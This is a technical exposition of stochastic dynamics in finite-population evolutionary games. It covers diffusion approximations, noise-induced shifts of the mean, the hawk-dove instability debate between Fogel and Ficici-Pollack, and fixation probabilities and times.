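This is the continuous version of the product formula. Its peak lies where A = B′/(2N), where B′ is the slope of B, rather than where A = 0. Under pairwise comparison, B is largest at x = 1/2, which pushes the peak away from one half. With b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the peak of the long-lived mixture is at about 0.808 instead of 0.8, not counting the self-exclusion correction of 0.001. The mean also shifts, by an amount calculated in the next section.

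An equivalent description follows a single population through time with a stochastic differential equation:

dx = A(x) dt + √(B(x)/N) dW,

where dW is Gaussian noise with variance dt. To simulate it, choose a short time step h, draw a standard normal number Z, add A(x)h + √(B(x)h/N) Z to x, and repeat. The noise must use the value of x at the start of the step. With mutation, B is above zero even at x = 0 and x = 1, so a step can overshoot these limits and the program needs a rule for bringing x back.

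In Claussen and Traulsen's binomial example, A is 1/2 − x and B is 1/2, so the Fokker-Planck solution is a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4N). These match the binomial's mean and variance, but the approximation is poor in the tails. For N = 100, the exact probability that everyone plays the first strategy is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the normal curve overestimates it by a factor of about 20 million. This error has no visible effect on the mean, but it can make estimates of how long a mixture lasts very inaccurate.

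In the 2006 paper, Traulsen and colleagues compared this solution with simulations of a snowdrift game under the Moran rule. They used b = 1, c = 0.25, N = 200 and u = 0.01, with mutants that always switch, and averaged over 100 million updates. The theoretical curves fitted the simulations well. The distribution peaked close to 0.5 under weak selection (w = 0.01), and the peak moved towards x* (about 0.856) under stronger selection.

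Mutation accounts for nearly all of the first result's distance from x*, and noise for little of it, because the corrected equilibrium at w = 0.01 is about 0.53. Mutation also limits how far the peak can move as selection strengthens. Even at w = 1, the maximum, the corrected equilibrium is about 0.81. Finite population size mainly widens the distribution, and does so more under weak selection.

### Gillespie simulation

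Daniel Gillespie developed his algorithm for chemical reactions, but it can also simulate a population one event at a time. It suits models in which individuals act at random moments, as with the alarm clocks described earlier, and it skips the rings that change nothing.

1. Calculate the rate of every possible event in the current state. With two cooperators in the four-player game, the rate of a step up is 4 × 0.155 = 0.62 per generation and the rate of a step down is 4 × 0.195 = 0.78.
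2. Add the rates, which gives 1.40, and draw the waiting time until the next event from an exponential distribution with mean 1/1.40. A uniform random number r between 0 and 1 gives the waiting time −ln(r)/1.40.
3. Choose the event with probability proportional to its rate. Here the next event is a step up with probability 0.62/1.40 = 0.44 and a step down otherwise.
4. Add the waiting time to the total for the state the population is leaving, change the state, and return to the first step.

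How the fourth step records states affects the result. Only mutation can change a uniform state, so events there are rare and each visit lasts a long time. In this example, a program that records the state once per event, without weighting by time, gives an average of 0.441 instead of 0.386 and puts the peak at one cooperator instead of none.

### Which method to use

| Method | Good for | Weakness |
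|---|---|---|
| Product formula | Two strategies, with changes of at most one per update | Does not cover Wright-Fisher or most games with more strategies |
| Eigenvector of the transition matrix | Wright-Fisher updating and quasi-stationary distributions | The matrix becomes too large when there are many states |
| Fokker-Planck or stochastic differential equation | Large populations, including those with several strategies | Unreliable for rare events and when u is far below 1/N |
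| Gillespie or other event-by-event simulation | Changing population sizes, networks and complicated rules | Sampling error and long running times |

For the standard two-strategy game there is little reason to simulate. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows that the computing time for the product formula grows in proportion to N and does not depend on the game. Matrix methods for one-step processes scale just as well if the program exploits the zeros in the matrix. Wright-Fisher updating gives a matrix with few zeros, so the time can grow as N³. Strong selection can make the ratios too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, but adding their logarithms instead of multiplying them usually solves this.

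Stochastic differential equations are most useful when N is very large. Traulsen and colleagues point out in their 2012 paper that the number of events per generation in an event-by-event simulation grows with N, whereas in the equation N changes only the size of the noise. They also explain that the equation fails when mutations are rare because it treats a strategy's share as continuous and so allows it to be arbitrarily close to zero, while in a real population the share can stay at exactly zero for a long time.

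### Run length, starting point and averaging window

Successive states of a simulation are correlated, so a long run contains far fewer independent observations than updates. With b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.1 and N = 1,000, a displacement from equilibrium takes about 25 generations to shrink by a factor of e, and the share of cooperators fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.045. For estimating the mean, every 50 generations or so count as one independent observation. A run of 10,000 generations has a standard error of 0.003, three times the self-exclusion correction. Reducing it to 0.0005 takes 400,000 generations.

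The starting point matters most when a population can get stuck. In Sandholm's example of 100 imitating players, a population in a uniform state at the lowest mutation rate goes 100,000 time units on average before a single mutant appears. In a run of 10,000 units, a population that starts there will probably stay uniform throughout, while one that starts at x* will probably stay mixed, so both runs will look as if they have converged.

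Hindersin and colleagues ran into this problem in a coordination game, where each strategy does best against itself and the population gets stuck with nearly everyone playing the same strategy. Their program stopped when the estimated distribution no longer changed much between checks. With strong selection, it stopped before the population had switched between the two strategies often enough. They recommend averaging several runs from different starting points and checking the result with a second method.

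Without mutation, the average share of cooperators depends on the averaging window. Suppose many populations of four start with two cooperators each, again with b = 6, c = 4 and w = 0.1. The average over all populations starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.359, the probability that cooperators take over, while the average over only those populations that still have both strategies approaches 0.478. An average over a fixed window mixes the two in proportions that depend on the window's length. For a comparison with x*, it is better to discard the first part of each run, stop at fixation and report how many populations reached it.

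### The order of limits

The stationary distribution is already a long-time limit, but what it converges to depends on whether N goes to infinity or the mutation rate u goes to zero first. If N increases at fixed u, the distribution concentrates at the deterministic equilibrium. *The deterministic limit of the Moran model* (2015) proves this for a Moran process with two types, mutation and selection, where the deterministic equation includes mutation and has a single stable equilibrium. Reducing u to zero afterwards moves that equilibrium to x*.

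Reducing u first gives a different answer. In the four-player game, the product formula then gives a 69% probability of no cooperators and a 31% probability of all cooperators, so the mean is 0.31. These percentages barely change as N grows, so the mean stays near 0.31 in this order but tends to 0.5 in the other. With b = 3 and c = 1, reducing u first raises the mean instead. For N = 100 and w = 0.1, the all-cooperator state is about two million times as likely as the no-cooperator state in the limit of rare mutation, so cooperation is close to 100% instead of 80%.

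Rare-mutation results apply only when the wait for a mutant to appear in a uniform population is much longer than the time a mixed population takes to lose a strategy. The wait for a mutant grows as 1/u, where u is the mutation rate. Losing a strategy takes an unlikely run of steps against selection, so the time required grows exponentially with N. Sandholm notes that the mutation rate must therefore get smaller as the population grows. For a large population with a stable mixture, the required rate soon becomes unrealistically low.

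Economists have deliberately used the limit of rare mutation. Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability in 1990. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, developed it for players who occasionally make mistakes. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability approaches a positive limit as the noise goes to zero. By this definition, both uniform states in the four-player game are stochastically stable and the mixed states are not. Sandholm points out that definitions vary because some authors also take N to infinity, either before or after taking the noise to zero.

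The concept is mainly used to choose between stable equilibria, and the choice can depend on how players make mistakes. In Sandholm's example, 100 hunters choose between hunting hare for a payoff of 2 and hunting stag for a payoff of 7x², where x is the share hunting stag. If hunters choose the better option but pick at random 10% of the time, nearly all the probability is on states with at least 88 hare hunters. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, as under the logit rule Sandholm uses, nearly all the probability is on the state where everyone hunts stag. Leaving the stag equilibrium takes fewer mistakes than leaving the hare equilibrium, but those mistakes lose more payoff.

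In the snowdrift game, the two orders of limits give different results because players imitate each other. Sandholm proves that the two orders agree for a broad class of rules in which players respond directly to payoffs and only sometimes choose the worse strategy. Under such a rule, a player in a population of defectors can switch to cooperation because it has the higher payoff, even with no cooperator to copy. The population therefore doesn't get stuck in uniform states, and both orders lead to x*.

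## Calculating how far noise moves the average

Random excursions above and below x* usually don't cancel out, because selection pulls the population back harder from one side than from the other. In the snowdrift game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.2 under pairwise comparison, x* = 0.8 and g = 0.5. Selection raises the share of cooperators by 0.0105 per generation if chance has reduced it to 70%, but lowers it by only 0.0045 if chance has raised it to 90%. This is because selection acts only when a cooperator and a defector meet, and 42% of random pairs are mixed at 70% cooperators, compared with 18% at 90%. The population therefore returns more slowly from above x*, spends more time there and averages slightly more than 80% cooperators.

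### The shift of the mean and of the peak

Once the distribution over states has settled, the average share of cooperators stops changing. The expected change A(x), averaged over the whole distribution, must then be zero. That is a different condition from A being zero at the average share. Write x = x* + u, where u is the displacement, and keep the first two terms of A near x*:

A ≈ A′u + ½A″u².

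Here A′ and A″ are the slope and the curvature of A at x*. Taking the average of both sides gives 0 = A′ × mean(u) + ½A″ × mean(u²). To leading order, the mean of u² is the variance, B/(2N|A′|), and A′ is negative at a stable equilibrium. Solving for the mean of u gives

shift of the mean = A″B/(4N A′²).

The noise B pushes the population away from x*, and the curvature A″ makes these deviations asymmetric. If the pull back toward x* were exactly proportional to the displacement, A″ would be zero and the mean would stay at x*, however large the noise. *Fixation in large populations* uses this linear approximation (an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process) for a mixture far from 0 and 1, with a long-term mean around the equilibrium. The approximation describes the spread well but leaves out the shift in the mean.

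Chemists do the same calculation for molecules in a small volume, using the physicist N. G. van Kampen's system-size expansion. *Approximate probability distributions of the master equation* (Thomas and Grima, 2014) gives the correction to the mean for any one-variable process of this kind. At this order, the correction is the sum of two terms. The first is the product of noise and curvature derived above. The second comes from any part of the rates that shrinks as 1/N, and for the snowdrift game with self-exclusion it equals the familiar −1/N.

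According to *How accurate are the non-linear chemical Fokker-Planck and chemical Langevin equations?* (2011), the expansion requires only a stable steady state. A snowdrift mixture without mutation has one but can still lose a strategy. The expansion does not capture this loss because its probability falls exponentially with N, faster than any power of 1/N. Without mutation, the formula therefore gives the mean of the quasi-stationary distribution.

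The peak follows from the Fokker-Planck solution, which has its maximum where A = B′/(2N). Near x*, A is about A′u, so

shift of the peak = −B′/(2N|A′|).

The peak moves towards the side with less noise, because a population that takes smaller random steps stays near the same place for longer. The mean can move by a different amount. If B were constant and A curved, the distribution would be skewed, and the mean would move while the peak stayed at x*.

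### Pairwise comparison

Under pairwise comparison A is g(x* − x) times B, so A/B is just g(x* − x), and the Fokker-Planck solution becomes

ρ(x) ∝ exp(−Ng(x − x*)²) / (x(1 − x)).

The numerator is a normal curve centred on x*, with variance 1/(2gN). The factor 1/(x(1 − x)) has its minimum at one half and rises towards both ends, so it tilts the curve away from one half. Noise pushes the mixture towards the nearer pure state: all cooperators if x* is above one half, all defectors if it is below. Both shift formulas give the same result here:

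(2x* − 1)/(2Ng x*(1 − x*)).

For x* = 0.8, g = 0.5 and N = 1,000, noise raises the average by 0.6/160 = 0.00375. Self-exclusion lowers it by 0.001, so the population should average 0.80275. The next table repeats the calculation for other snowdrift games with the same g and N.

| x* | Noise | Self-exclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.0010 | −0.0010 |
| 0.6 | +0.0008 | −0.0010 | −0.0002 |
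| 0.7 | +0.0019 | −0.0010 | +0.0009 |
| 0.8 | +0.0038 | −0.0010 | +0.0028 |
| 0.9 | +0.0089 | −0.0010 | +0.0079 |

At x* = 0.6 the two corrections almost cancel, so a simulation there could make finite populations appear to follow the replicator equation exactly. When x* is below one half, both corrections lower cooperation.

Only the noise term depends on selection strength, so weaker selection can change which correction is larger. But the copying probability must stay between 0 and 1, so g can be at most 1/x* when x* is above one half. Substituting g = 1/x* into the formula shows that, for any snowdrift game with x* above 3/4, noise adds more cooperators than self-exclusion removes at every permitted selection strength.

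Shifts of this size are hard to see in a simulation. With x* = 0.8, g = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the share of cooperators fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.032, more than ten times the total shift. Reducing the standard error of the mean to 0.0005 takes about 100,000 generations.

Speeding up the whole process does not change the shift, which depends only on the balance between selection and noise. Traulsen and colleagues mention a variant of pairwise comparison in which both members of a pair can switch strategy, which doubles both the speed of selection and the variance rate. A″ and B both double and A′² quadruples, so the shift is unchanged.

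### When the expansion becomes unreliable

At N = 100, again with x* = 0.8 and g = 0.5, the formula gives a shift of +0.0375 from noise. The standard deviation is 0.1, so a population of pure cooperators is only two standard deviations from equilibrium, and A(x) changes substantially over the range that the population covers. Solving A = B′/(2N) exactly, instead of only near x*, puts the peak at 0.86 rather than 0.8375. The formula for the density also has a minimum near 0.93 and rises beyond it, which means the population often comes close to losing its defectors. Near that boundary, the formula for a lasting mixture no longer holds. For N = 100, the expansion therefore gives the sign and rough size of the shift, but an accurate value requires the eigenvector method.

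In very small populations, the curvature formula can get even the direction of the shift wrong. In the four-player game with mutation, the corrected equilibrium was 0.352, nearer to zero cooperators than to all cooperators. The formula predicts a downward shift, but the exact mean was higher, at 0.386. That population spends 61% of its time in a uniform state, where selection has nothing to act on and mutation pulls towards an even split. Noise therefore weakens selection relative to mutation. An expansion around the equilibrium can't capture this effect because the population is seldom there.

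### Rules that divide by average fitness

If we write the expected change as A(x) = k(x)(x* − x), where k is the strength of the pull per unit of displacement, the average shifts by −k′B/(2Nk²), where k′ is the slope of k. The average therefore moves towards the side where k is smaller.

Under pairwise comparison, k is g x(1 − x). Under the Moran rule, it is g x(1 − x)/f̄, where average fitness f̄ also varies with the share of cooperators. For the snowdrift game with w = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the mean shifts by +0.0100 under the Moran rule and +0.00375 under pairwise comparison. Most of the difference comes from the doubled variance rate. Some comes from the average fitness of 1.28 at equilibrium, which weakens the pull, and a little from the rise of f̄ with cooperation. The peak shifts by 0.0093, slightly less than the mean. With the equivalent hawk-dove payoffs, each lower by 2, average fitness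 is 0.88 and the shift of the mean falls to +0.0070.

In these examples, f̄ changes the size of the shift. With stronger selection, f̄ can also reverse the shift's direction, as it did in the simulations at the centre of a long argument over the hawk-dove game.

### Do finite populations leave the equilibrium?

David Fogel and Gary Fogel began the argument in 1995 with simulations in which a hawk-dove population started exactly at its predicted equilibrium of 7/12 hawks but did not stay there. Fogel, Fogel and Andrews (1997) extended the simulations in *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies* and concluded that an evolutionarily stable strategy may explain a finite population's behaviour poorly, even under conditions close to those of the infinite model. In *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies in small populations*, Fogel, Andrews and Fogel (1998) varied the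 strength of selection and how thoroughly players mixed. They reached the same conclusion for small populations, even with fairly weak selection and persistent mixing.

Ficici and Pollack replied in 2000 that there were several causes and that finite population size was not the most important. The 1995 experiments used truncation selection, which ranks the population by payoff and replaces the worst half with copies of the best half. Suppose that 55% of the population are hawks. This is below the equilibrium share of 7/12, so hawks earn more than doves and fill the upper half of the ranking. The next generation then consists entirely of hawks, regardless of population size.

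A population that starts from other shares also becomes all hawk, but later. When the hawk share is just above 7/12, doves earn more and double their numbers, which cuts the hawks to about 1/6. The hawks then double to 1/3 and again to 2/3, after which the doves double. Any small difference in the starting share also doubles each generation, so the hawk share changes erratically until it lands between one half and 7/12, and the population then becomes all hawk. In the 1995 control experiment, which had fixed payoffs and no mutation, the population went to all hawks at once.

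The other 1995 experiments added random payoffs. When two hawks fought, one received 50 and the other −100, instead of −25 each. When two doves met, one received 40 and the other −10, instead of 15 each. Populations of 60 and 600 then showed erratic or briefly cyclical behaviour. Without mutation, a population of 6,000 ended up all hawk. Ficici and Pollack suspected that each player in the largest population had enough encounters for its payoffs to average out, restoring the behaviour of the control. They didn't test this, but it fits the results, and the argument about the upper half of the ranking does not depend on it. The truncation experiments are therefore poor evidence about the effect of finite size.

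The 1997 paper also used roulette-wheel selection, which is the same as Wright-Fisher sampling. Each strategy gets a slice of the wheel proportional to its total fitness, and N independent spins choose the N members of the next generation. This rule does have a stable equilibrium at 7/12 in an infinite population. But the players could not meet themselves, and the authors tested their averages against 7/12 without correcting for this exclusion. The remaining question was whether roulette-wheel sampling moves the average when players can meet themselves.

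### The 2000 experiment

Ficici and Pollack used fixed payoffs, no mutation, and let players play against themselves. They started each population at exactly 7/12 hawks, so they chose population sizes divisible by 12. For each of five sizes, they ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations and recorded the mean share of hawks in each run. They also computed the expected share at generation 100 from the full matrix of transition probabilities.

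The averages all fell below 7/12, or 0.58333. The table also gives a prediction from a version of the shift formula for whole generations.

| N | Observed mean | Transition matrix, generation 100 | Generational formula | t-value against 7/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.57817 | 0.57801 | 0.57833 | −16.1 |
| 120 | 0.58068 | 0.58076 | 0.58083 | −12.0 |
| 300 | 0.58230 | 0.58232 | 0.58233 | −6.7 |
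| 600 | 0.58286 | 0.58283 | 0.58283 | −5.3 |
| 900 | 0.58298 | 0.58300 | 0.58300 | −4.5 |

The generational formula starts from the map f, which turns the share of hawks p in one generation into the expected share in the next. After adding 26 to every payoff to keep fitness positive, as Ficici and Pollack did, a hawk has fitness 76 − 75p and a dove 41 − 15p. Hence

f(p) = p(76 − 75p)/(41 + 20p − 60p²).

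At p = 7/12 both fitnesses are 32.25. The map has slope f′ = 0.548 there, so a small displacement loses about 45% of its size each generation. Its second derivative is f″ = −0.782. The roulette wheel adds sampling noise with variance p(1 − p)/N. In the long run, the variance V must be equal to what remains of the previous generation's variance plus the new noise, V = f′²V + p(1 − p)/N. Therefore

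V = p(1 − p)/(N(1 − f′²)) = 0.347/N.

Averaging the map in the same way as A(x) gives a shift of f″V/(2(1 − f′)), which is −0.300/N. At N = 60 this predicts a mean of 0.5783, and the observed mean was 0.5782. The prediction is within one standard error of the observed mean at all five population sizes. The continuous-time formula gives 0.5795 at N = 60, about four standard errors too high, because it assumes that the population changes little in one generation, but here selection removes almost half of a displacement in that time.

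Multiplying the shift by N gives a loss of 0.3 hawks at every population size, or 0.3 out of 525 in the largest population. The deviation is still statistically significant because 100 runs of 2,000 generations measure the mean very precisely. The t-values shrink as N grows because the shift falls as 1/N and the standard error only as 1/√N.

Excluding self-play from the same simulation would have raised the average by two thirds of a hawk. The two corrections would then have added up to +0.37 hawks, putting the average above 7/12 instead of below it. Comparing the average only with 7/12, as the 1997 paper does, cannot separate the two corrections.

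Fogel and colleagues were right that the average moves and that statistical tests can detect the shift. But the roulette-wheel results give little support to their broader conclusion that the equilibrium may explain finite populations poorly. At N = 60, the average is half a percentage point from the predicted value. The fluctuations matter far more than this shift. Their standard deviation is 0.076, so the number of hawks in a single generation of 60 typically differs from the predicted 35 by four or five. Counting one such population once would therefore be a weak test of the theory.

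### Why the average fell

Ficici and Pollack explained the direction in which noise moves the average by how quickly a population returns to equilibrium from each side. The equilibrium proportion of hawks is 7/12. If the proportion starts 0.25 below that, at one third, it rises by 0.081 in the next generation, whereas if it starts 0.25 above, it falls by 0.130. They counted the generations needed to get within 0.0001 of equilibrium and found that the approach from below always took longer.

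In 2007 the same two authors proved the general result with a Markov model of the period before either strategy disappears. When selection is asymmetric around the equal-payoff share, the average generally differs from that share, because the population settles into a distribution over states in which the stronger pull on one side balances the weaker pull on the other. This balance means that A(x) averages to zero, which is the starting point for the shift formula.

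Before that proof, Liekens, ten Eikelder and Hilbers (2004) had computed exact stationary distributions for Wright-Fisher populations with mutation in *Predicting Genetic Drift in 2 × 2 Games*. Their hawk-dove game is a useful test because its equilibrium is exactly half hawks. A hawk earns 1 against a hawk and 4 against a dove, while a dove earns 2 against a hawk and 3 against a dove. Players can play themselves, and mutation is equally likely in either direction. Even so, the average moved towards doves, and they gave the same explanation, that the population takes longer to return from the dove side. For 20 players and a mutation rate of 1%, the generational formula gives an average of about 47.6% hawks.

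With mutation at 0.1%, Liekens and colleagues found the mean much further towards doves. The generational formula cannot explain this larger shift. A population of 20 sometimes loses one strategy, and with so few mutations, about 50 generations pass before a mutant brings it back. All-dove populations last longer than all-hawk ones because a lone hawk among doves is only about 30% fitter, while a lone dove among hawks is almost 80% fitter. The all-dove state was the most common, with a probability of 0.378.

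### The same game with the opposite sign

Under pairwise comparison, noise would raise the average in Ficici and Pollack's game, because the equilibrium of 7/12 is closer to all hawks than to all doves. The largest payoff difference is 35, which limits w to 1/35. At that value g is 12/7, and a displacement decays at a rate of 0.42 per generation, close to the 45% under the roulette wheel. The pull toward equilibrium is therefore similar under the two rules near that point, but it differs on either side.

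| Update rule | Pull from 0.1 below 7/12 | Pull from 0.1 above 7/12 | Shift at N = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | 0.041 | 0.049 | −0.0050 |
| Pairwise comparison, w = 1/35 | 0.043 | 0.037 | +0.0033 |

The difference comes from average fitness. Hawks injure each other, so average fitness falls steeply as they become more common, from 36.7 at the lower point to 26.7 at the upper one. Roulette-wheel selection depends on relative fitness, so a given payoff difference counts for more when average fitness is low, and the pull is stronger where there are many hawks. Pairwise comparison uses only payoff differences, so its pull differs between the two points only through the factor x(1 − x), which is smaller on the hawk side. In the game that Liekens and colleagues studied, x(1 − x) is symmetric around the equilibrium, so pairwise comparison without self-exclusion would produce no shift.

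The constant added to keep fitness positive can change the direction of the shift. With a constant of 26, the roulette wheel lowers the share of hawks. A larger constant makes relative differences in fitness smaller, so changes in average fitness matter less. Setting k′ to zero for this game shows that the shift vanishes at a constant of about 67. Above that, the roulette wheel also favours hawks. The replicator equilibrium is 7/12 whatever the constant. Whether noise favours hawks or doves therefore depends on both the update rule and the baseline fitness.

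### Sampling with less noise

Ficici and Pollack also tried choosing the next generation with James Baker's stochastic universal sampling, which spins the roulette wheel once with N equally spaced pointers instead of N times with one. In a population of 60, a strategy whose expected number of offspring is 35.4 then gets either 35 or 36. Under the ordinary roulette wheel, the number would vary with a standard deviation of almost 4.

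In a sample run with 61 players, the population stayed as close to 7/12 as whole numbers allow. With 100 players, the average did not differ significantly from 7/12 in a t-test. This is expected from the shift formula, because the number of hawks now has a sampling variance of at most 1/4, instead of about N/4. Selection is still asymmetric, but the noise that causes the shift almost disappears.

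Ficici and Pollack concluded that the equilibria of evolutionary game theory can persist in finite populations if the selection method is suitable. This is useful advice for evolutionary algorithms, where the programmer chooses the method. It answers the Fogels' question about nature less well, because animals do not coordinate their births to keep the totals close to their expected values. Ficici and Pollack did not try to apply their results to biology.

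### Generation 100 is not the infinite-time limit

In their 2000 paper, Ficici and Pollack correctly note that, without mutation, the expected share of hawks after infinite time is the probability that the population ends up all hawks. But they incorrectly say that the expected share at generation 100 closely approximates this limit. The claim looks plausible because their calculated curves level off within about ten generations.

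The curves level off because the distribution around 7/12 settles long before an appreciable number of populations lose a strategy. For this game with N = 60, fixation takes billions of generations, according to a calculation based on the most likely route to a pure state. The values at generation 100 are therefore means of the quasi-stationary distribution.

The same calculation shows that the infinite-time average falls towards zero hawks as N grows, whereas the average at generation 100 rises towards 7/12. The probability of a route falls as e^(−cN), where c is the sum over generations of the relative entropy between the sampled share and the expected share. The smallest c is about 0.41 for routes ending in all doves and 0.45 for routes ending in all hawks. Ignoring factors that change more slowly with N, all doves is therefore roughly e^(0.04N) times as likely as all hawks. That ratio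 is about ten for a population of 60 and about 10¹⁵ for a population of 900.

The mistake doesn't affect the comparison in the table, because the simulations also ended long before fixation was likely and so measured the quasi-stationary mean.

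## How long a mixture lasts and which strategy replaces it

Without mutation, the shift formulas hold only until one strategy disappears, so they are useful only if that takes a long time. How long it takes and which strategy remains both depend on how hard it is for noise to move the population from x* to each end of the range, where only one strategy is left.

### The fixation probability

Let φ_i be the probability that cooperators take over a population that now has i of them. The next update adds a cooperator, removes one or changes nothing, so

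φ_i = p_up φ_{i+1} + p_down φ_{i−1} + (1 − p_up − p_down) φ_i.

With γ_i for the ratio p_down/p_up at i cooperators, this rearranges to

φ_{i+1} − φ_i = γ_i (φ_i − φ_{i−1}).

Each increment in the probability is thus γ_i times the one before. The increments must add up to one, because φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, and therefore

φ_i = (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1⋯γ_{i−1}) / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1⋯γ_{N−1}).

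In the four-player game with b = 6 and c = 4, the three ratios are 1, 1.31 and 1.73. Two cooperators then take over with probability 2/5.57, or 0.359, as given earlier.

The main example here is again b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.2 under pairwise comparison, with x* = 0.8 and g = 0.5. To keep the equilibrium at exactly 0.8, players can play themselves. (Excluding self-play would lengthen the times below by up to about a quarter.) The ratio is then

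γ = [1 − g(x* − x)]/[1 + g(x* − x)].

A lone cooperator among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.56, compared with 0.01 without selection. A lone defector among 99 cooperators also earns more than the residents, but it takes over with probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Either mutant can invade, and if it survives the first few generations, the population settles near 80% cooperators. From there, the defectors are far more likely to die out than the cooperators.

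The lone cooperator's chance of taking over tends to 4/7 as N grows. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, found the same pattern for the Moran rule. In a game with a stable mixture, one of the two mutants keeps a fixed chance of taking over as N grows, while the other's chance shrinks exponentially. The successful mutant needs more time to take over in larger populations.

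### Why the wait grows exponentially

To lose its defectors, the population has to climb from 80% cooperators to 100% while selection pushes it back. Above x*, a step down is more likely than a step up by the factor γ. The time the population spends at each share falls by roughly this factor with every further cooperator, so the last mixed state is rarer than the equilibrium by the product of all these factors. There are 0.2N of them, and a product of that many numbers grows exponentially with N. Its logarithm is the barrier exponent,

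N × ∫ ln γ dx, taken from x* to 1.

When selection is not too strong, ln γ is close to 2g(x − x*), and the integral is g(1 − x*)². In the example this gives an exponent of 0.02N. In the other direction, the population has to lose four times as many individuals, and selection against the loss strengthens with distance from x*. The exponent therefore grows with the square of the distance, to about 0.32N, or 0.329N with the exact logarithm.

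| | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier exponent towards all cooperators | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Barrier exponent towards all defectors | 32.9 | 329 |
| Mean time until one strategy is lost, from 80% cooperators | 150 generations | 2.6 billion generations |
| The same without selection | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
| Probability that defectors take over | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | below 10⁻¹³³ |

When a strategy disappears, it is therefore almost always defection, although the replicator equation predicts that defectors will stay at 20% forever. At N = 100, selection makes the mixture last only 50% longer than it would without selection, and a simulation of 10,000 generations will almost certainly end with all cooperators. At N = 1,000, the chance of losing either strategy in a run of that length is about four in a million.

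Antal and Scheuring calculated how long a lone mutant takes to take over in different types of game. If one strategy dominates, or if each is the best reply to itself, the time in generations grows only as the logarithm of N. Without selection, it is N − 1 generations under the Moran rule. The time grows exponentially with N only when the game has a stable mixture, and if x* is close to 0 or 1, this growth may not appear until N is large. In one of their games with x* near 1, fixation in small populations was faster than without selection.

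They also proved that when a lone defector takes over, it takes on average exactly as long as when a lone cooperator does, however different their chances of taking over are. Any path from one cooperator to N has a mirror image that runs backwards from N − 1 cooperators to none. The two paths last equally long, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every such pair, so the average times are equal.

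*Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* gives formulas for a mixture's lifetime, including the factors in front of the exponential. Assaf and Mobilia write the probability of each state x as e^(−NS(x)) and solve for S directly, a technique called the WKB method. For N = 1,000, their formula gives 2.5 billion generations, close to the exact 2.6 billion. For N = 100, it gives 116 generations instead of 150, because the method requires a barrier exponent well above one. They also find that under the Moran rule with fairly weak selection, the exponents are half those under linear pairwise comparison at the same w. The Moran rule is twice as noisy, so a population under it needs to be about twice as large for its mixture to last as long.

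### Where the diffusion approximation fails

The Fokker-Planck equation, or diffusion approximation, gives the exponents by the same calculation, except that it replaces the logarithm of p_up/p_down with 2A/B, which here is 2g(x* − x). The two agree near x*, where steps up and down are almost equally likely. With almost no cooperators left, the logarithm is 0.847 and the approximation is 0.8. These errors add up over the steps towards all defectors, so the exponent for that outcome is 0.320N instead of 0.329N.

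Because the shortfall of 0.009N is in an exponent, the approximation overstates the probability of a defector takeover by a factor of about 2.5 at N = 100 and roughly 9,000 at N = 1,000. For the likely exit, the shortfall is only 0.00003N, which gives an error of 3% at N = 1,000. The approximation is therefore reliable for the lifetime of this mixture but badly wrong about the probability of the rarer outcome.

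The diffusion approximation, or Fokker-Planck equation, is well known to describe large fluctuations poorly. Zhou and Qian call this problem "diffusion's dilemma", and *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection* (2009), a short companion to Assaf and Mobilia's paper, avoids the equation for this reason. *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* studies a game in which each strategy does best against itself. With rare mutation, the population has two stable mixtures and occasionally jumps from one to the other. Deville and Galiardi note that the diffusion approximation gives the wrong formula for the waiting time between jumps, but they could not distinguish it from the correct one at the population sizes they could simulate. This is only limited reassurance, because jumps seen in a simulation cross low barriers, for which the error in the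 exponent of the waiting time is also small.

The diffusion approximation can even predict the wrong winner. *Stochasticity, Selection, and the Evolution of Cooperation in a Two-Level Moran Model* (McLoone, Fan and colleagues, 2018) used it to find which strategy takes over a large snowdrift population under the Moran rule when fitness equals payoff. It found that, as N grows, cooperators almost surely take over if the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b is below 0.796, and defectors do if it is above. Antal and Scheuring's formula, which keeps the logarithm, compares the average of ln π_C over all shares from 0 to 1 with the average of ln π_D, and gives a threshold of about 0.817. At c/b = 0.8 and N = 1,000, cooperators have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over under the diffusion approximation, but are almost certain to take over in the exact chain.

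Under the Moran rule, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to take over when c/b = 0.817, even though cooperators are a clear minority at that equilibrium (x* = 0.31). Defectors earn nothing from each other, so average fitness is lowest where they are common, and under the Moran rule selection then strongly favors the last few cooperators. Under pairwise comparison, the two strategies are equally likely to take over when x* = 1/2, or c/b = 2/3, apart from the small effect of self-exclusion.

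McLoone and colleagues suggest that their threshold might help explain high levels of cooperation in nature. This is doubtful for a single large population because cooperators would take too long to win. In one of the cases they plot, with c/b = 0.3 and N = 1,000, cooperators take over only after about ten million generations. They also point out that their simulations at N = 1,000 stayed close to the replicator equilibrium over 100 generations.

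### How population size changes the winner

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, calculated the fixation probability when a mixture lasts for a while. They used the Fermi rule, a version of pairwise comparison in which a cooperator replaces a defector with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_C − π_D))), where β is the strength of selection. The ratio γ is then a simple exponential, so the long sums reduce to a short formula that holds for any β. They checked the formula against simulations with 20 players, using 10,000 runs for each starting point.

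In a snowdrift game with x* = 1/2, the chance that cooperators took over was about 15% at β = 0.05 and about 2% at β = 0.1, and it hardly changed as the starting share of cooperators varied between 25% and 75%. The fixation probability has this plateau because the population first settles near equilibrium, after which its starting point has little effect on the outcome.

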